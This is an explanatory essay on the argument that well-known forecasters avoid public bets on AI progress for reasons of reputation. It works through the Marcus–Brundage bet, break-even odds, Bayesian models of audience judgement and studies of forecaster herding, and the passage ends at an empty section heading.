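# Why well-known people rarely bet on their AI forecasts: the argument from reputation

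## What does it mean to bet publicly on AI, and what is the argument about reputation?

A public bet is a wager between named people, with published terms, on a stated claim. People who disagree about artificial intelligence sometimes make such bets, usually about what AI systems will be able to do by a certain date. The best-known people in the debate seldom do, although many of them state bold forecasts in interviews and essays. One explanation is that someone with a large audience would lose more standing by losing a bet than they would gain by winning one. If so, the record of AI bets mostly reflects what less prominent people believe, and prominent people's forecasts are rarely tested this way. Here, "public figure" and "well-known forecaster" both mean someone whose forecasts reach a wide audience before they make any bet.

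### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage set out a bet they signed on 30 December 2024. Marcus is a scientist and author known for his scepticism about generative AI. Brundage is a policy researcher who expects fast progress and had left OpenAI that October after six years. If AI systems can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Marcus had issued similar challenges before, notably to Elon Musk. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) disputed Musk's claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range and flexibility of a human mind.

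An ordinary adult might be able to do four of the ten tasks: follow a new film and know when to laugh, answer questions about a new novel, write a short biography without made-up facts, and pick up an unfamiliar video game within hours. Two need professional skill: writing legal briefs that cite no invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The other four are at the limit of what the most able people can do. AI would have to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human help. It would also have to translate proofs from ordinary mathematical prose into a symbolic form that a computer can check. A system that managed all six of the easier tasks would still need to do two of these four.

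Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide who has won a bet. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes them as the small print of a prediction market (a market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens). For example, a question about whether Iran's leader Khamenei would be "out of power" must specify whether detention counts. Traders have coined a rude word for someone who predicts an event correctly but loses on a technicality.

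The terms of the Marcus–Brundage bet leave much to a panel of judges, whom the two men choose by agreement. The judges may consult anyone and take months. They are to ask whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort as a guide, so a task can count even if no company has built the system for it. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten completely separate systems are not. In the comments under the bet's announcement, Marcus added that he is not a judge himself, and that for a film with a deliberately ambiguous plot he would accept "hard to say" with reasons on each side.

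Readers still found gaps in the terms. One pointed out that they do not specify how often a system must succeed, so a single fluke might count. Another noted that 10,000 lines of code could be a routine website or something much harder, such as a compiler. The proof task changed after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. Under a test now proposed in a footnote, a system would have to succeed on all 20 papers, though one of the test's limits is still listed as "TBA".

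Bettors can write criteria that need almost no judging. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus Abramovitch tied their wager to the published revenues of three prominent AI-related companies, which anyone can look up. One condition is that Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in some quarter up to the end of 2026. But these revenues are only a proxy for what the two disagree about. Abramovitch thought that if he lost, it would most likely be because of something odd, such as fraud at one of the companies, which would settle the bet but reveal little about the AI market.

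### Odds and the break-even probability

Brundage puts up ten dollars for every dollar that Marcus puts up, which is what odds of 10:1 means here. Let p be the probability that AI does eight of the tasks in time. Brundage then has a chance p of winning $2,000 for his charity and a chance 1 − p of losing $20,000. The bet is worth taking, on the money alone, if

p × 2,000 > (1 − p) × 20,000,

which works out to p > 20,000 / 22,000, or 10/11, about 91%. This is his break-even probability: the chance of winning above which accepting a bet is worthwhile. In any two-sided bet it equals a bettor's own stake divided by the sum of both stakes. Marcus therefore needs only 2,000 / 22,000, or 1/11, about 9%.

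In the market-crash bet, Remmelt put $5,000 against Abramovitch's $25,000, and both men also published what they thought their chances were.

| Bettor | Own stake | Other side's stake | Break-even probability | Own stated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage | $20,000 | $2,000 | 91% | none given |
| Marcus | $2,000 | $20,000 | 9% | none given |
| Remmelt | $5,000 | $25,000 | 17% | about 25% |
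| Abramovitch | $25,000 | $5,000 | 83% | about 96% |

Remmelt expects to gain $2,500 on average by his own estimate (a quarter of $25,000, minus three quarters of $5,000), and Abramovitch expects to gain $3,800 by his. Both sides of a bet can expect to gain whenever their probabilities fall on opposite sides of the break-even probability set by the odds.

It also means that accepting a bet reveals less about a person's beliefs than one might think. Marcus could believe that AI has a 2% chance of doing eight tasks, or an 85% chance, and take the same side either way. The terms include a warning not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Brundage's side is more informative, since he must put the chance above 91% if he cares about the money.

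Forecasts on Metaculus, a site where members of the public post probabilities, were far below that. On 6 January 2025, a week after the signing, the 54 forecasters on its question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. (That is an early reading and may not reflect opinion now.) At 17%, his side of the bet has an expected loss of about $16,000. So either Brundage was far more confident than the crowd, or the expected dollars were not his main reason for betting.

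### Money and standing

A footnote gives some reason to suspect the latter. In it, both men pledge to donate their own stakes whoever wins. If Brundage wins, he still gives away $20,000, but to a charity he picks. The bet therefore decides where the money goes, and neither man can profit from it.

Suppose that each man would have given his sum away even without the pledge, and that Brundage values a dollar to Marcus's charity at some fraction of a dollar to his own. If he wins, $2,000 moves to the charity he prefers, and if he loses, $20,000 moves away from it. The ratio is still ten to one, so he still needs a 91% chance of winning to break even, whatever the fraction. But the closer he comes to valuing the charities equally, the less he has to gain or lose from these transfers, and if he values them equally, the money gives him no reason to care who wins.

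The only personal stake left in this bet is reputation, the standing that a bettor can gain or lose with an audience, apart from the money. This is more or less acknowledged in the terms, which describe the wager as a "trackable test" of Brundage's stated views and as a contribution to public discussion. Once reputation counts, the 91% threshold no longer determines whether someone should accept the bet. Someone who was 70% sure might sensibly accept if his audience would respect him for betting at all, and someone who was 97% sure might refuse if a loss would hurt his reputation for years.

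How much reputation each side gains or loses depends on what the audience takes the result to mean, so the terms of the bet matter here too. In a January 2025 comment preserved in Scene Wiki's *Miles Brundage*, a page in an archive of his blog, the blogger Scott Alexander thought Brundage had given Marcus terms that were too easy. Alexander said Marcus's public statements sound like the view that modern AI is mostly hype, but the bet is about Nobel-calibre discoveries and Pulitzer-calibre books. He worried that AI might make such a discovery in 2026 but narrowly fail to write such a book, and that Marcus could then claim victory over the optimists despite progress most people would consider startlingly fast.

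The terms are more favourable to Brundage than that example suggests, because they allow two failures. A system that failed at both the book and the screenplay would still win him the bet if it did everything else. But the general complaint seems right, because a sceptic can win this bet and still have been wrong about much of what he is known for saying.

### Three claims in one argument

The argument from reputation contains three claims, though people usually present it as a single thought. Any of the three could be true while the others are false.

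Reputational asymmetry is the claim that a well-known forecaster who bets publicly could lose more standing than they could gain. The claim is about incentives, so it could be true even if nobody had ever offered a public figure a bet.

Another claim in the argument is that if prominent people stay away, most AI bets come from lesser-known people or from contrarians (people whose view most of the relevant experts or the public reject when the bet is made). The result would be a selection effect, a distortion that arises because those who bet differ from those who do not, and a list of AI bets would be an unrepresentative sample of expert opinion. But prominent people might also decline because they are busy or the terms are bad, and the sample would then be just as unrepresentative without any asymmetry in reputation. Conversely, the asymmetry might be real and some prominent people might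 still bet, for publicity or on principle.

Marcus is an awkward case for this claim. He has a large audience, and he did bet. He is also known as a contrarian, but Metaculus forecasters gave his side of this bet an 83% chance, which made Brundage the contrarian. Whether someone is a contrarian on a bet depends on how the question is written, and their general reputation can be a poor guide.

The remaining claim is that famous people's stated probabilities go untested. The lack of bets does not establish this, because a probability can be tested without a bet. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives AI a 91% chance of doing the eight tasks scores 0.008 if it does them and 0.83 if it does not. A forecaster who gives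 17% scores 0.69 if it does them and 0.03 if it does not. Scoring a forecast this way requires only a stated probability, a date and a clear question.

Public forecasts often don't include a probability. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has studied political forecasters since the 1980s, complained in a 2012 conversation that pundits protect themselves with words like "could". He said that, depending on the context, listeners may take "could" to mean a probability of one in ten million or one of 0.6 or 0.7. A public figure who talks that way would leave most of their forecasts untested, however many bets they took.

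Tetlock's early results suggest why the testing matters. When the political analysts in his studies said they were 80 or 90% confident, they were often right only 60 or 70% of the time. An analyst with that record who felt 92% sure would think Brundage's side of a 10:1 bet was a good deal, but would lose heavily over many such bets.

### Where the argument comes from

The idea of reputational asymmetry comes from forecasting tournaments, in which many people give probabilities on the same questions and the organisers score them for accuracy. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Agency, a research arm of the US intelligence services, began a large tournament. A team that Tetlock helped to lead did conspicuously well with volunteers from outside the agencies.

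David Brooks described the results in "Forecasting Fox", a New York Times column of 21 March 2013. The web page for Tetlock (2015), in *A Short Course in Superforecasting*, reprints it. Brooks wanted the forecasts on the president's desk and guessed that the intelligence agencies would hate the idea. His whole argument on the point, in a column about something else, was one sentence saying that "high-status old vets" had "nothing to gain and much to lose" from a comparison with a bunch of outsiders.

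Tetlock raised the same problem in the 2015 course, which was transcribed by Edge, a website for conversations among scientists and writers. He hoped that tournaments would improve public debate but doubted that the leading pundits would ever enter one. He asked why "high status incumbents" should join a contest on equal terms when the best they can do is keep the status they already have. His example was the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, who doesn't return the phone call.

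Brooks asserts that there is much to lose and nothing to gain, while Tetlock's question requires only that there be nothing to gain. Other remarks Tetlock made in the same session suggest that the loss may be modest. He argued that a pundit's status depends on a community of fellow believers, which forgives a great deal. He mentioned Dick Morris, the commentator who forecast a surge for Mitt Romney in the 2012 election and later explained that he had wanted to encourage his own side. Tetlock did think that such a miss looks bad for a pollster, but it may do a partisan very little harm.

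Neither man measured how a bad forecast affects anyone's reputation, and both were talking about tournaments. Bets are less risky for a reputation in some ways and riskier in others. A tournament averages over many questions, so a poor result is hard to blame on luck, whereas a single lost bet is easy to explain away. A bettor can also negotiate the terms. But a lost bet has a named winner and makes a simple news story, which a middling rank among thousands of forecasters does not.

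One piece of evidence from the session fits the argument badly. Dan Gardner, Tetlock's co-author on *Superforecasting*, had asked a number of pundits whether they would take part in a tournament anonymously, and Tetlock reported that fewer than 10% were willing, even though anonymity would remove the public embarrassment. It would also remove the public credit, and some of them may have doubted that their names would stay secret. Tetlock did not say how many people Gardner had asked or what reasons they gave.

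## Why would a well-known forecaster lose more from a bet than they could gain?

Brooks and Tetlock both treated it as obvious that high-status forecasters have little to gain from a contest with outsiders. A reader made the same point about bets in a comment on a July 2013 Econlib post by Bryan Caplan, an economist who thinks scholars should bet on their views. The reader compared famous people to heavyweight boxers who avoid high-profile fights once they have made their names.

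### Where the difference might come from

An audience that already thinks highly of a forecaster expects them to win, so a win changes few minds, while a loss is a surprise and may change many. A forecaster the audience has never heard of has no reputation to lose.

The opponent's status also matters. In an earlier post on Econlib (2010), Caplan said he prefers to bet against famous people. His example was the economist Julian Simon, who won a bet about metal prices against Paul Ehrlich, a biologist known for his warnings about overpopulation. Caplan thought the win would have been much less impressive against "a random Malthusian". By the same reasoning, a famous person gets little credit for beating someone obscure, while the obscure challenger gains some attention as soon as the famous person accepts, and keeps it even after losing.

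A bet also leaves a dated record, which makes a failed forecast harder to explain away. People already stake their reputations whenever they say something that others can check. The blog post *Reputation bets* gives the example of recommending a book, since anyone who reads it and likes it will think better of the person who recommended it. Similarly, a public figure who forecasts AGI by 2027 will look somewhat foolish if it doesn't arrive, even without a bet. Only the extra standing at risk matters for the decision to bet, and that depends on how easily the forecaster could have explained the failure away without one.

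Experts seem to be good at explaining away failed forecasts. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that professional observers of world politics accepted the idea that history had nearly gone differently when it excused their mistaken predictions, but rejected it when it challenged their theories. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, lists some of the defences that Tetlock later catalogued in a book: only the timing was wrong, the outcome was a close call, or the expert was unlucky.

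A deadline rules out the excuse about timing, but a losing bettor can still use the others. If AI does seven of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Brundage will have lost, but he could fairly say that it was close. Because a bettor who can't deny a loss can still explain it, the extra damage from having bet may be smaller than the argument from reputation implies.

### Adding reputation to the break-even probability

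Suppose that each side stakes the same sum, S. Let G be the value of the standing that a bettor gains by winning, and L the value of the standing they lose by losing, both in dollars. (G is what the bettor would pay for the gain, and L is what they would pay to avoid the loss.) If p is their chance of winning, the bet is worth accepting when

p × (S + G) > (1 − p) × (S + L),

which rearranges to

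p > (S + L) / (2S + G + L).

If G and L are both zero, the break-even probability for an even-money bet is 50%. Real values for G and L are hard to find, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a famous forecaster would gain $5,000 worth of reputation by winning and lose $50,000 worth by losing. At a stake of $1,000, they need at least a 51,000 / 57,000 chance of winning, or about 89%, to break even. An unknown forecaster who would gain $20,000 worth and lose only $1,000 worth needs 2,000 / 23,000, or about 9%. The unknown forecaster could therefore think the claim is probably false and still sensibly bet on it for the publicity.

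If the unknown forecaster would get $1,500 worth of attention even from losing, L is −$1,500. They would come out $500 ahead after paying the $1,000 stake, so the bet is worth taking even with no chance of winning.

The size of the stake makes a large difference to both people. With the same invented values of G and L, their break-even probabilities are:

| Stake on each side | Famous forecaster | Unknown |
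|---|---|---|
| $100 | 91% | 5% |
| $1,000 | 89% | 9% |
| $25,000 | 71% | 37% |
| $1 million | 51% | 50% |

As the stake grows, the money increasingly outweighs the reputation, and both figures move towards 50%. A famous person who turns down a small bet to protect their reputation should therefore be more willing to take a large one, if they can afford it.

But a million-dollar bet would also attract much more publicity. If that raised L to $1 million and G to $100,000, the famous forecaster would need to be about 65% confident. If it raised L and G a thousandfold, the same increase as in the stake, they would again need to be 89% confident.

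### Is a $100 bet about the money?

In a 2010 post, Caplan replied to a reader who had argued that the bets on his site were too small to mean anything, because a couple of hundred dollars is nothing to an upper-middle-class academic. The reader thought only a bet of $25,000 or more would show real conviction. Caplan answered that if a couple of hundred dollars were nothing, it would be easy to get academics to bet, but in practice it was "like pulling teeth". He had struggled to find anyone to bet him $100 on whether US unemployment would be lower than Europe's over the next ten years.

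He guessed that small sums deter more than 95% of the people who disagree with him. His two explanations were that many spouses disapprove of betting and that a $100 bet always puts reputation and bragging rights at stake too.

The invented figures fit this, since the famous forecaster's break-even probability is 91% whether the stake is $100 or $1. In a comment under the post, Zac Gochenour objected that if reputation is the real deterrent, a small sum adds almost nothing to what the bet reveals, and when two people bet only their reputations, other people can't tell how sure they are. He suggested finding people who make extraordinary claims and offering them larger bets at much better than even odds.

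Another commenter worked on a trading floor, where people who earned far more than professors bet each other as little as a quarter. One trader taped the quarters he had won above his desk. The commenter thought the sum hardly mattered, because a bet is useful for making both sides specify what will happen, when, and with what probability.

A third commenter doubted that most people would risk much of their reputation by betting. Someone who has made a career of saying one thing risks a lot by betting on it, but a pundit who covers many subjects can sometimes be wrong, and most of their readers will never hear of the bet. For that pundit, L might be smaller than $100, and the money would be the main thing at risk.

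### What a sensible audience would conclude

The $50,000 and $5,000 figures for the famous forecaster were assumptions. We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to check whether an audience would really react so unequally.

Suppose that good forecasters win 70% of their bets and ordinary ones win 50% (these figures are also invented), and that the audience is 90% sure a well-known forecaster is good. The audience should then expect the forecaster to win with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 68%. A win raises the probability that the forecaster is good to 0.63 / 0.68, or 92.6%, and a loss lowers it to 0.27 / 0.32, or 84.4%. For an unknown forecaster whom the audience is only 10% sure about, a win raises the probability to 13.5% and a loss lowers it to 6.3%.

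So the well-regarded forecaster does have more to lose: about 5.6 percentage points, against a possible gain of about 2.6. But they are also more than twice as likely to win as to lose, and the two effects cancel:

0.68 × 2.65 − 0.32 × 5.63 = 0.

This would happen with any other figures too. Before the bet, the audience's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates it might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is. (If it expected to think better of someone on average after the bet, it should think better of them already.) Let q be the audience's probability that the forecaster wins. Then

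q × gain = (1 − q) × loss, so loss / gain = q / (1 − q).

The right-hand side is the audience's odds of a win. The economist Rick Harbaugh (2023) sums this up in *Embarrassment Aversion* as "gambling over skill is a fair gamble". So a difference in size between the gain and the loss shouldn't by itself deter anyone from betting.

When no money is at stake, the break-even probability, L / (G + L), therefore equals q. A bettor who cares only about how skilled they look, and who values every percentage point equally, should accept whenever they put their chance of winning higher than the audience does.

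This makes the earlier dollar figures look rather extreme. For L to be ten times G, the audience would have to give the famous person a 91% chance of winning, but in the example even good forecasters win only 70% of the time. The unknown's gain of twenty times the loss is even harder to explain this way, because the audience would have to give them less than a 5% chance. Most of that gain would have to be attention, which needn't average out to zero because it isn't a judgement of skill.

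The same reasoning applies to the bet between Marcus and Brundage. An early Metaculus forecast gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. If an audience agreed with that forecast, its opinion of Marcus would fall about five times as much if he lost as it would rise if he won. The reverse would be true for Brundage, which might help explain why he accepted such poor odds on the money.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known researchers on AI risk, have made a bet with only reputation at stake. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it 16%. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit, because he had given that outcome twice Christiano's probability. If it didn't, Christiano would get only an eighth of a bit, because his probability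 for that outcome was only slightly higher than Yudkowsky's (92% against 84%).

Christiano therefore stood to lose about eight times as much as he could gain. He accepted anyway, and by his own estimate the bet was worth taking, because he gave himself a 92% chance of winning. But he said he was uneasy about it and would have preferred a position closer to 50–50. He lost the bet. A later commenter reports that the prediction market on the question resolved to "yes" in 2025 and that Christiano confirmed the result.

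It's less clear how much standing Christiano lost. He had originally written that if Yudkowsky won, people should from then on give Yudkowsky's expert opinion twice the weight of his own. A reader thought this was far too much, given how little effort either man had put into the question, and suggested something more like 1.05 times. Christiano largely agreed and moved the claim to a footnote. If people who take scorekeeping this seriously would barely change how much weight they give each man after one bet, the effect on a sensible audience may be tiny.

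### When a fair gamble is worth refusing

Losing standing would hurt some people more than gaining the same amount would help them. Suppose a broadcaster only interviews experts if it is at least 85% sure they are good, and it is 90% sure that the well-regarded forecaster in the example is good. Winning would raise that to 92.6% and gain the forecaster nothing, but losing would lower it to 84.4%, and they would lose the interviews. The unknown forecaster has no interviews to lose. Harbaugh mentions the opposite case of a manager hoping for promotion, who may benefit from a more variable reputation.

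Harbaugh's model assumes that people dislike uncertainty about how skilled they look, and especially dislike looking inept. He works out how much a gamble must pay on average to make up for this, and calls the amount the embarrassment premium.

In Harbaugh's main example, an observer is 50% sure that someone is skilled. If that person takes a long shot, with a one in five chance of success, winning raises the estimate to 90% and losing lowers it to 40%. If they take a safe bet, with a four in five chance, winning raises the estimate only to 60% and losing lowers it to 10%. The average estimate after either bet is still 50%. But for the kind of dislike Harbaugh uses as an illustration, the premium is six times as high for the safe bet, because losing it is so humiliating.

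Well-known forecasters often face something like the safe bet, because audiences expect them to win. The premium remains even as the stakes approach zero, which fits Caplan's trouble with $100 bets. But the preference for long shots can reverse if observers don't know the odds, and many people who hear that someone lost a bet will never learn them. Harbaugh assumes that people dislike looking inept but doesn't measure that dislike, so field studies are needed to find out whether real forecasters behave this way.

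Private doubt can deter forecasters from betting even if they have no special dislike of losing. The audience in the example gives the well-regarded forecaster a 68% chance of winning. If the forecaster secretly suspects that they are ordinary, with only a 50% chance of winning, they should expect the bet to lower their standing by about 1.5 percentage points on average. If they know that they are good, with a 70% chance, they should expect to gain less than 0.2 points, which gives them almost no reason to accept. A forecaster might also trust their general ability but know that they stated this forecast more boldly than they believe it.

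The remaining possibility is that the audience isn't sensible and treats any lost bet as an error, even though someone who takes generous odds on an unlikely event should expect to lose. Remmelt took such odds in the market-crash bet, and this audience would think he had blundered if he lost.

In *Forecasting the Trumpocalypse*, Gardner describes how people made this mistake after the 2016 US election. Most analysts had given Hillary Clinton a 70 to 95% chance of winning, and when she lost, people confidently declared them wrong, even though a candidate with a 70% chance should lose 30% of the time. Gardner calls this the "wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy". Suppose that, in the running example, losing the bet lowered the audience's estimate from 90% to 70%, instead of to the 84.4% given by Bayes' rule. The break-even probability for a bet that stakes only reputation would then rise from 68% to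 88%.

Evidence on how audiences treat failed forecasts is mixed. In Hidden Brain's *Guessing Games*, Tetlock said that a forecaster who gives a number is much more exposed to embarrassment than one who uses a vague phrase such as "distinct possibility". But *When unlikely outcomes occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2019) compared forecasts in words and in numbers, and found that an apparent miss damaged a communicator's credibility least when the forecast was a number. Both could be right, because "distinct possibility" commits the speaker to less than "unlikely", which suggests that the event won't happen.

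Neither of these is about bets, but Caplan's *Hail Bob Murphy* (Econlib, 2012) is. Caplan complained that observers were "cackling with glee" because Murphy had lost a bet about inflation. He thought Murphy deserved far more respect than all the people who had claimed to know future inflation without betting on it. This is only one man's impression of some commentary, but it suggests that some audiences punish a lost bet more than an equally wrong forecast.

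### What does it cost to refuse?

This argument assumes that refusing a bet leaves a forecaster's reputation unchanged. If audiences took refusal as a sign of doubt, refusing would also damage that reputation, and in theory the damage could be large.

Economists have studied a similar problem with firms that can choose whether to reveal the quality of their products. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) explains the standard argument, called unravelling. Customers can't tell the silent firms apart, so the best of them gains by revealing its quality. That lowers the average quality of the remaining silent firms, so the next best gains by revealing too, and so on. In the end, customers correctly assume the worst about any firm that stays silent.

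Something like this could happen with bets. Suppose five well-known forecasters have made the same public claim, but their real confidence in it is 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%, and accepting a bet would reveal that confidence. If all five refuse, the audience assumes that each has the average confidence, 70%, so the two most confident do better by accepting. The other three then average 60%, so the forecaster at 70% accepts as well. The last two average 55%, so the forecaster at 60% also accepts. Only the forecaster at 50% still refuses, and the audience can now infer that low confidence from the refusal. Caplan hopes for roughly this effect. In his 2013 post, he argued that a norm of betting would lead frivolous thinkers to silence themselves, which would make serious ones easier to find.

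The argument fails if people often refuse to bet for reasons unrelated to their confidence, such as being busy, disliking gambling or objecting to the terms. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Must you bet your views?* (2009), worried that a duty to bet would become a "tax upon ideas". Suppose that 50 out of 100 well-known forecasters are confident and 50 are doubtful. None of the doubtful would bet, and 80% of the confident would refuse for unrelated reasons. Ninety people then refuse, of whom 40 are confident. When one of them refuses, the audience should lower its probability that they are confident from 50% to 44%. If only 10% of the confident refused for unrelated reasons, that probability should fall to 9%.

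A famous person might accept a six-point drop in the audience's estimate to avoid the risk of losing publicly. If some of the other confident forecasters refuse for the same reason, refusing looks even more innocent. If 45 of the 50 confident forecasters refuse, the audience should lower its estimate only to 47%.

Audiences may also trust silence too much. Jin and colleagues ran an experiment in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. According to the unravelling argument, a receiver who sees nothing should guess 1. Senders did reveal the highest numbers almost every time, but some hid middling numbers, and this paid off because receivers guessed too high. Receivers made fewer mistakes when they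 got immediate and repeated feedback, but people who follow public bets on AI may wait years for any.

Silence can be attractive even if the audience is suspicious of it. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018), the finance professors Philip Bond and Yao Zeng consider people who dislike risk and are unsure what their audience wants. One example is a politician who can't tell whether voters would rather see a high or low income on a tax return. In their model, people with extreme information keep quiet and those in the middle disclose. They cite studies that found top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and the highest-rated restaurants didn't disclose their hygiene ratings.

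A forecaster with a large following may be equally unsure. Some followers would admire a bet, but others might think it confrontational or greedy, as Robin Hanson suggests in Overcoming Bias' *Why Do Bets Look Bad?*

In Harbaugh's model, much also depends on what observers expect. If they expect nobody to bet, they learn nothing from a refusal, and betting is the risky choice. If they expect everyone to bet, refusing becomes riskier, and people may accept a dare to avoid looking unsure of themselves. Either custom could sustain itself. Harbaugh also considers gambles whose outcome everyone will see even if nobody takes them, which is usually true of AI forecasts. In that case, refusing a long shot that succeeds can be more embarrassing than taking one that fails.

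A forecaster may lose little by refusing to bet, but the economist Eli Dourado argues in *Some points on betting* that a refusal still carries information about what someone believes, because the expected winnings should often outweigh the drawbacks of betting. He does accept several of the excuses. People have a lot riding on their own success, so betting on their beliefs adds to a risk that is already too large. He also thinks Cowen's fame gives him a partial excuse. Cowen had more than twenty times as many Twitter followers as Dourado, who already felt bombarded with challenges and imagined that receiving so many more must be exhausting. Dourado also worries that a norm of betting would scare people into repeating conventional views to avoid being asked to bet.

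How much we can learn from a refusal depends on who refuses. With the invented figures and a $1,000 stake, a famous forecaster's refusal shows only that they put their chance of winning below 89%. A famous forecaster who sincerely thought the claim was 80% likely would refuse, so it would be unfair to call them a hypocrite. If they accepted, that would be strong evidence that they believed it. An unknown forecaster who accepts shows only that they put their chance above 9%, while refusing would suggest that they hardly believe the claim. So if famous people mostly refuse and unknown people mostly accept, we learn little about what either group believes.

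## What do studies of professional forecasters show about reputation and risk-taking?

Stock analysts, newsletter writers and business economists publish forecasts for a living, and their careers depend partly on how those forecasts turn out. They don't usually bet against named opponents, but each time they publish, they choose how much of their reputation to risk by staying close to other people's forecasts or departing from them. Economists have studied these choices to find out whether established forecasters take fewer risks than newcomers, as the argument from reputation would suggest, or more. Psychologists also have some evidence from trying to persuade experts to have their forecasts scored.

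### Experts who agreed to be scored, and pundits who refused

For a book he published in 2005, Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the growth of emerging markets. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, recall that the experts were wary and cooperated only after he promised them anonymity. He reported which styles of thinking did well or badly, but did not name the people. For example, experts who disliked leaving questions open were especially likely to overrate their long-range forecasts in their own field, and they resisted admitting mistakes.

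The need for this promise of anonymity suggests that the experts were worried about their reputations, but it doesn't show that they had more to lose than to gain. Someone with the dislike of looking inept that Harbaugh describes would want anonymity even if a good score would help them as much as a bad one would hurt them. Some experts' employers may also not have wanted their staff to predict wars in public.

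More than 90% of the pundits Gardner approached refused, even when offered anonymity. When another participant in the Edge session said he remembered Friedman being willing to do it anonymously, Tetlock replied that Friedman was not among the few who had agreed, though he wouldn't name them.

These refusals don't show that fear of public embarrassment is unimportant. In an anonymous tournament, S, G and L in the break-even formula are all zero, so even a pundit who is terrified of losing in public might refuse just because they would rather spend the time on a column. To measure the effect of that fear, Gardner would have had to offer some pundits a tournament under their own names, with credit for the winners, and others one that published only good results.

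The survey does suggest that other drawbacks matter, including a private one. Tetlock told the Edge audience that forecasters can tell they aren't aiming purely at accuracy if they feel their probabilities shift when they enter a tournament. A columnist who writes as if a war were almost certain, but then enters 60% on a tournament form, makes the unwelcome discovery that his columns overstated his confidence, even if nobody else sees the form. Tetlock thought that pundits use vague language to protect their self-image as well as their public image.

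Pundits also have a professional reason to avoid being precise. Tetlock described the pundit's art as appearing to make risky predictions without making them. Another participant, Rory Sutherland, pointed out that broadcasters stop inviting people who qualify everything they say. So a pundit needs to sound bold while avoiding claims that someone could score. A tournament interferes with both, whether or not it publishes forecasters' names.

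The volunteers who joined Tetlock's team for the tournament that began in 2011 faced a much easier choice, because they could win some public credit by doing well and would lose almost none by doing badly. Barbara Mellers, who worked on the project with him, says that other people could see only the scores of the top 10%, and everyone else could remain anonymous. We can therefore learn little from the volunteers' enthusiasm about whether unknown people would accept a bet in which the loser is named.

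### How economists measure boldness

Researchers usually measure how bold a forecast is by its distance from the consensus, which is normally the average of all forecasts. If the consensus is that the economy will grow by 2% next year, a forecast of 2.1% is cautious and one of 4% is bold. Economists call it herding when forecasters deliberately stay closer to the consensus than their own information warrants.

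Herding can make sense for a forecaster who worries about their job. Suppose growth turns out to be zero. Nearly everyone was wrong, including the person who forecast 2.1%, so that person's employer may reasonably blame a shock that nobody could have foreseen. The person who forecast 4% doesn't have that excuse, because their forecast was far from everyone else's.

Forecasters may herd more as they become established because they have a reputation to protect, or they may herd less because their position is secure enough to survive a few mistakes. The argument from reputation relies on the first possibility.

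### Stock analysts: newcomers are more cautious

Brokerages employ analysts to forecast companies' earnings. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, even when the study adjusted for accuracy. Bold forecasts tend to be less accurate, so without that adjustment, a penalty for boldness could simply be a penalty for being wrong.

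The newcomers behaved as if they understood this. They stayed closer to the consensus than experienced analysts did, published later, and revised their forecasts more often. Waiting lets an analyst see what others have published, and frequent revision lets them move with the group.

Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, classified each earnings forecast as herding or bold. Bold forecasts came more often from analysts with more experience, a better record of accuracy, or a job at a larger brokerage. Analysts who covered many industries were less bold, perhaps because they knew each one less well.

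Both findings seem to conflict with the argument from reputation, because the people with the strongest reputations took the most risk. But the earlier example of a Bayesian audience, in which good forecasters win 70% of their bets and ordinary ones win 50%, can help explain them. The table shows how much the result of one bet changes the audience's estimate of the probability that a forecaster is good, depending on how sure the audience was beforehand.

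| Audience's estimate before the bet | Gain from a win (percentage points) | Loss from a defeat (percentage points) | Loss divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 8.3 | 12.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

The forecaster in the bottom row has the worst ratio of loss to gain, but also the smallest loss, because the audience has almost made up its mind about them. A newcomer in a serious job is more like the forecaster in the second row. Their employer thought they were promising but doesn't yet know whether they are any good, so a single mistake can badly damage their reputation.

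How much this helps a famous AI forecaster depends on which row of the table they belong in. An eminent scientist whose audience is sure of their general ability may still have no record of forecasting AI, and the audience may be much less sure how well they can do it. A percentage point may also be worth more to someone whose speaking fees depend on it. Hong and colleagues measured dismissals, and a columnist with a loyal readership or the head of a company does not face the same danger of dismissal as a junior analyst.

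### When a prominent position makes mistakes more costly

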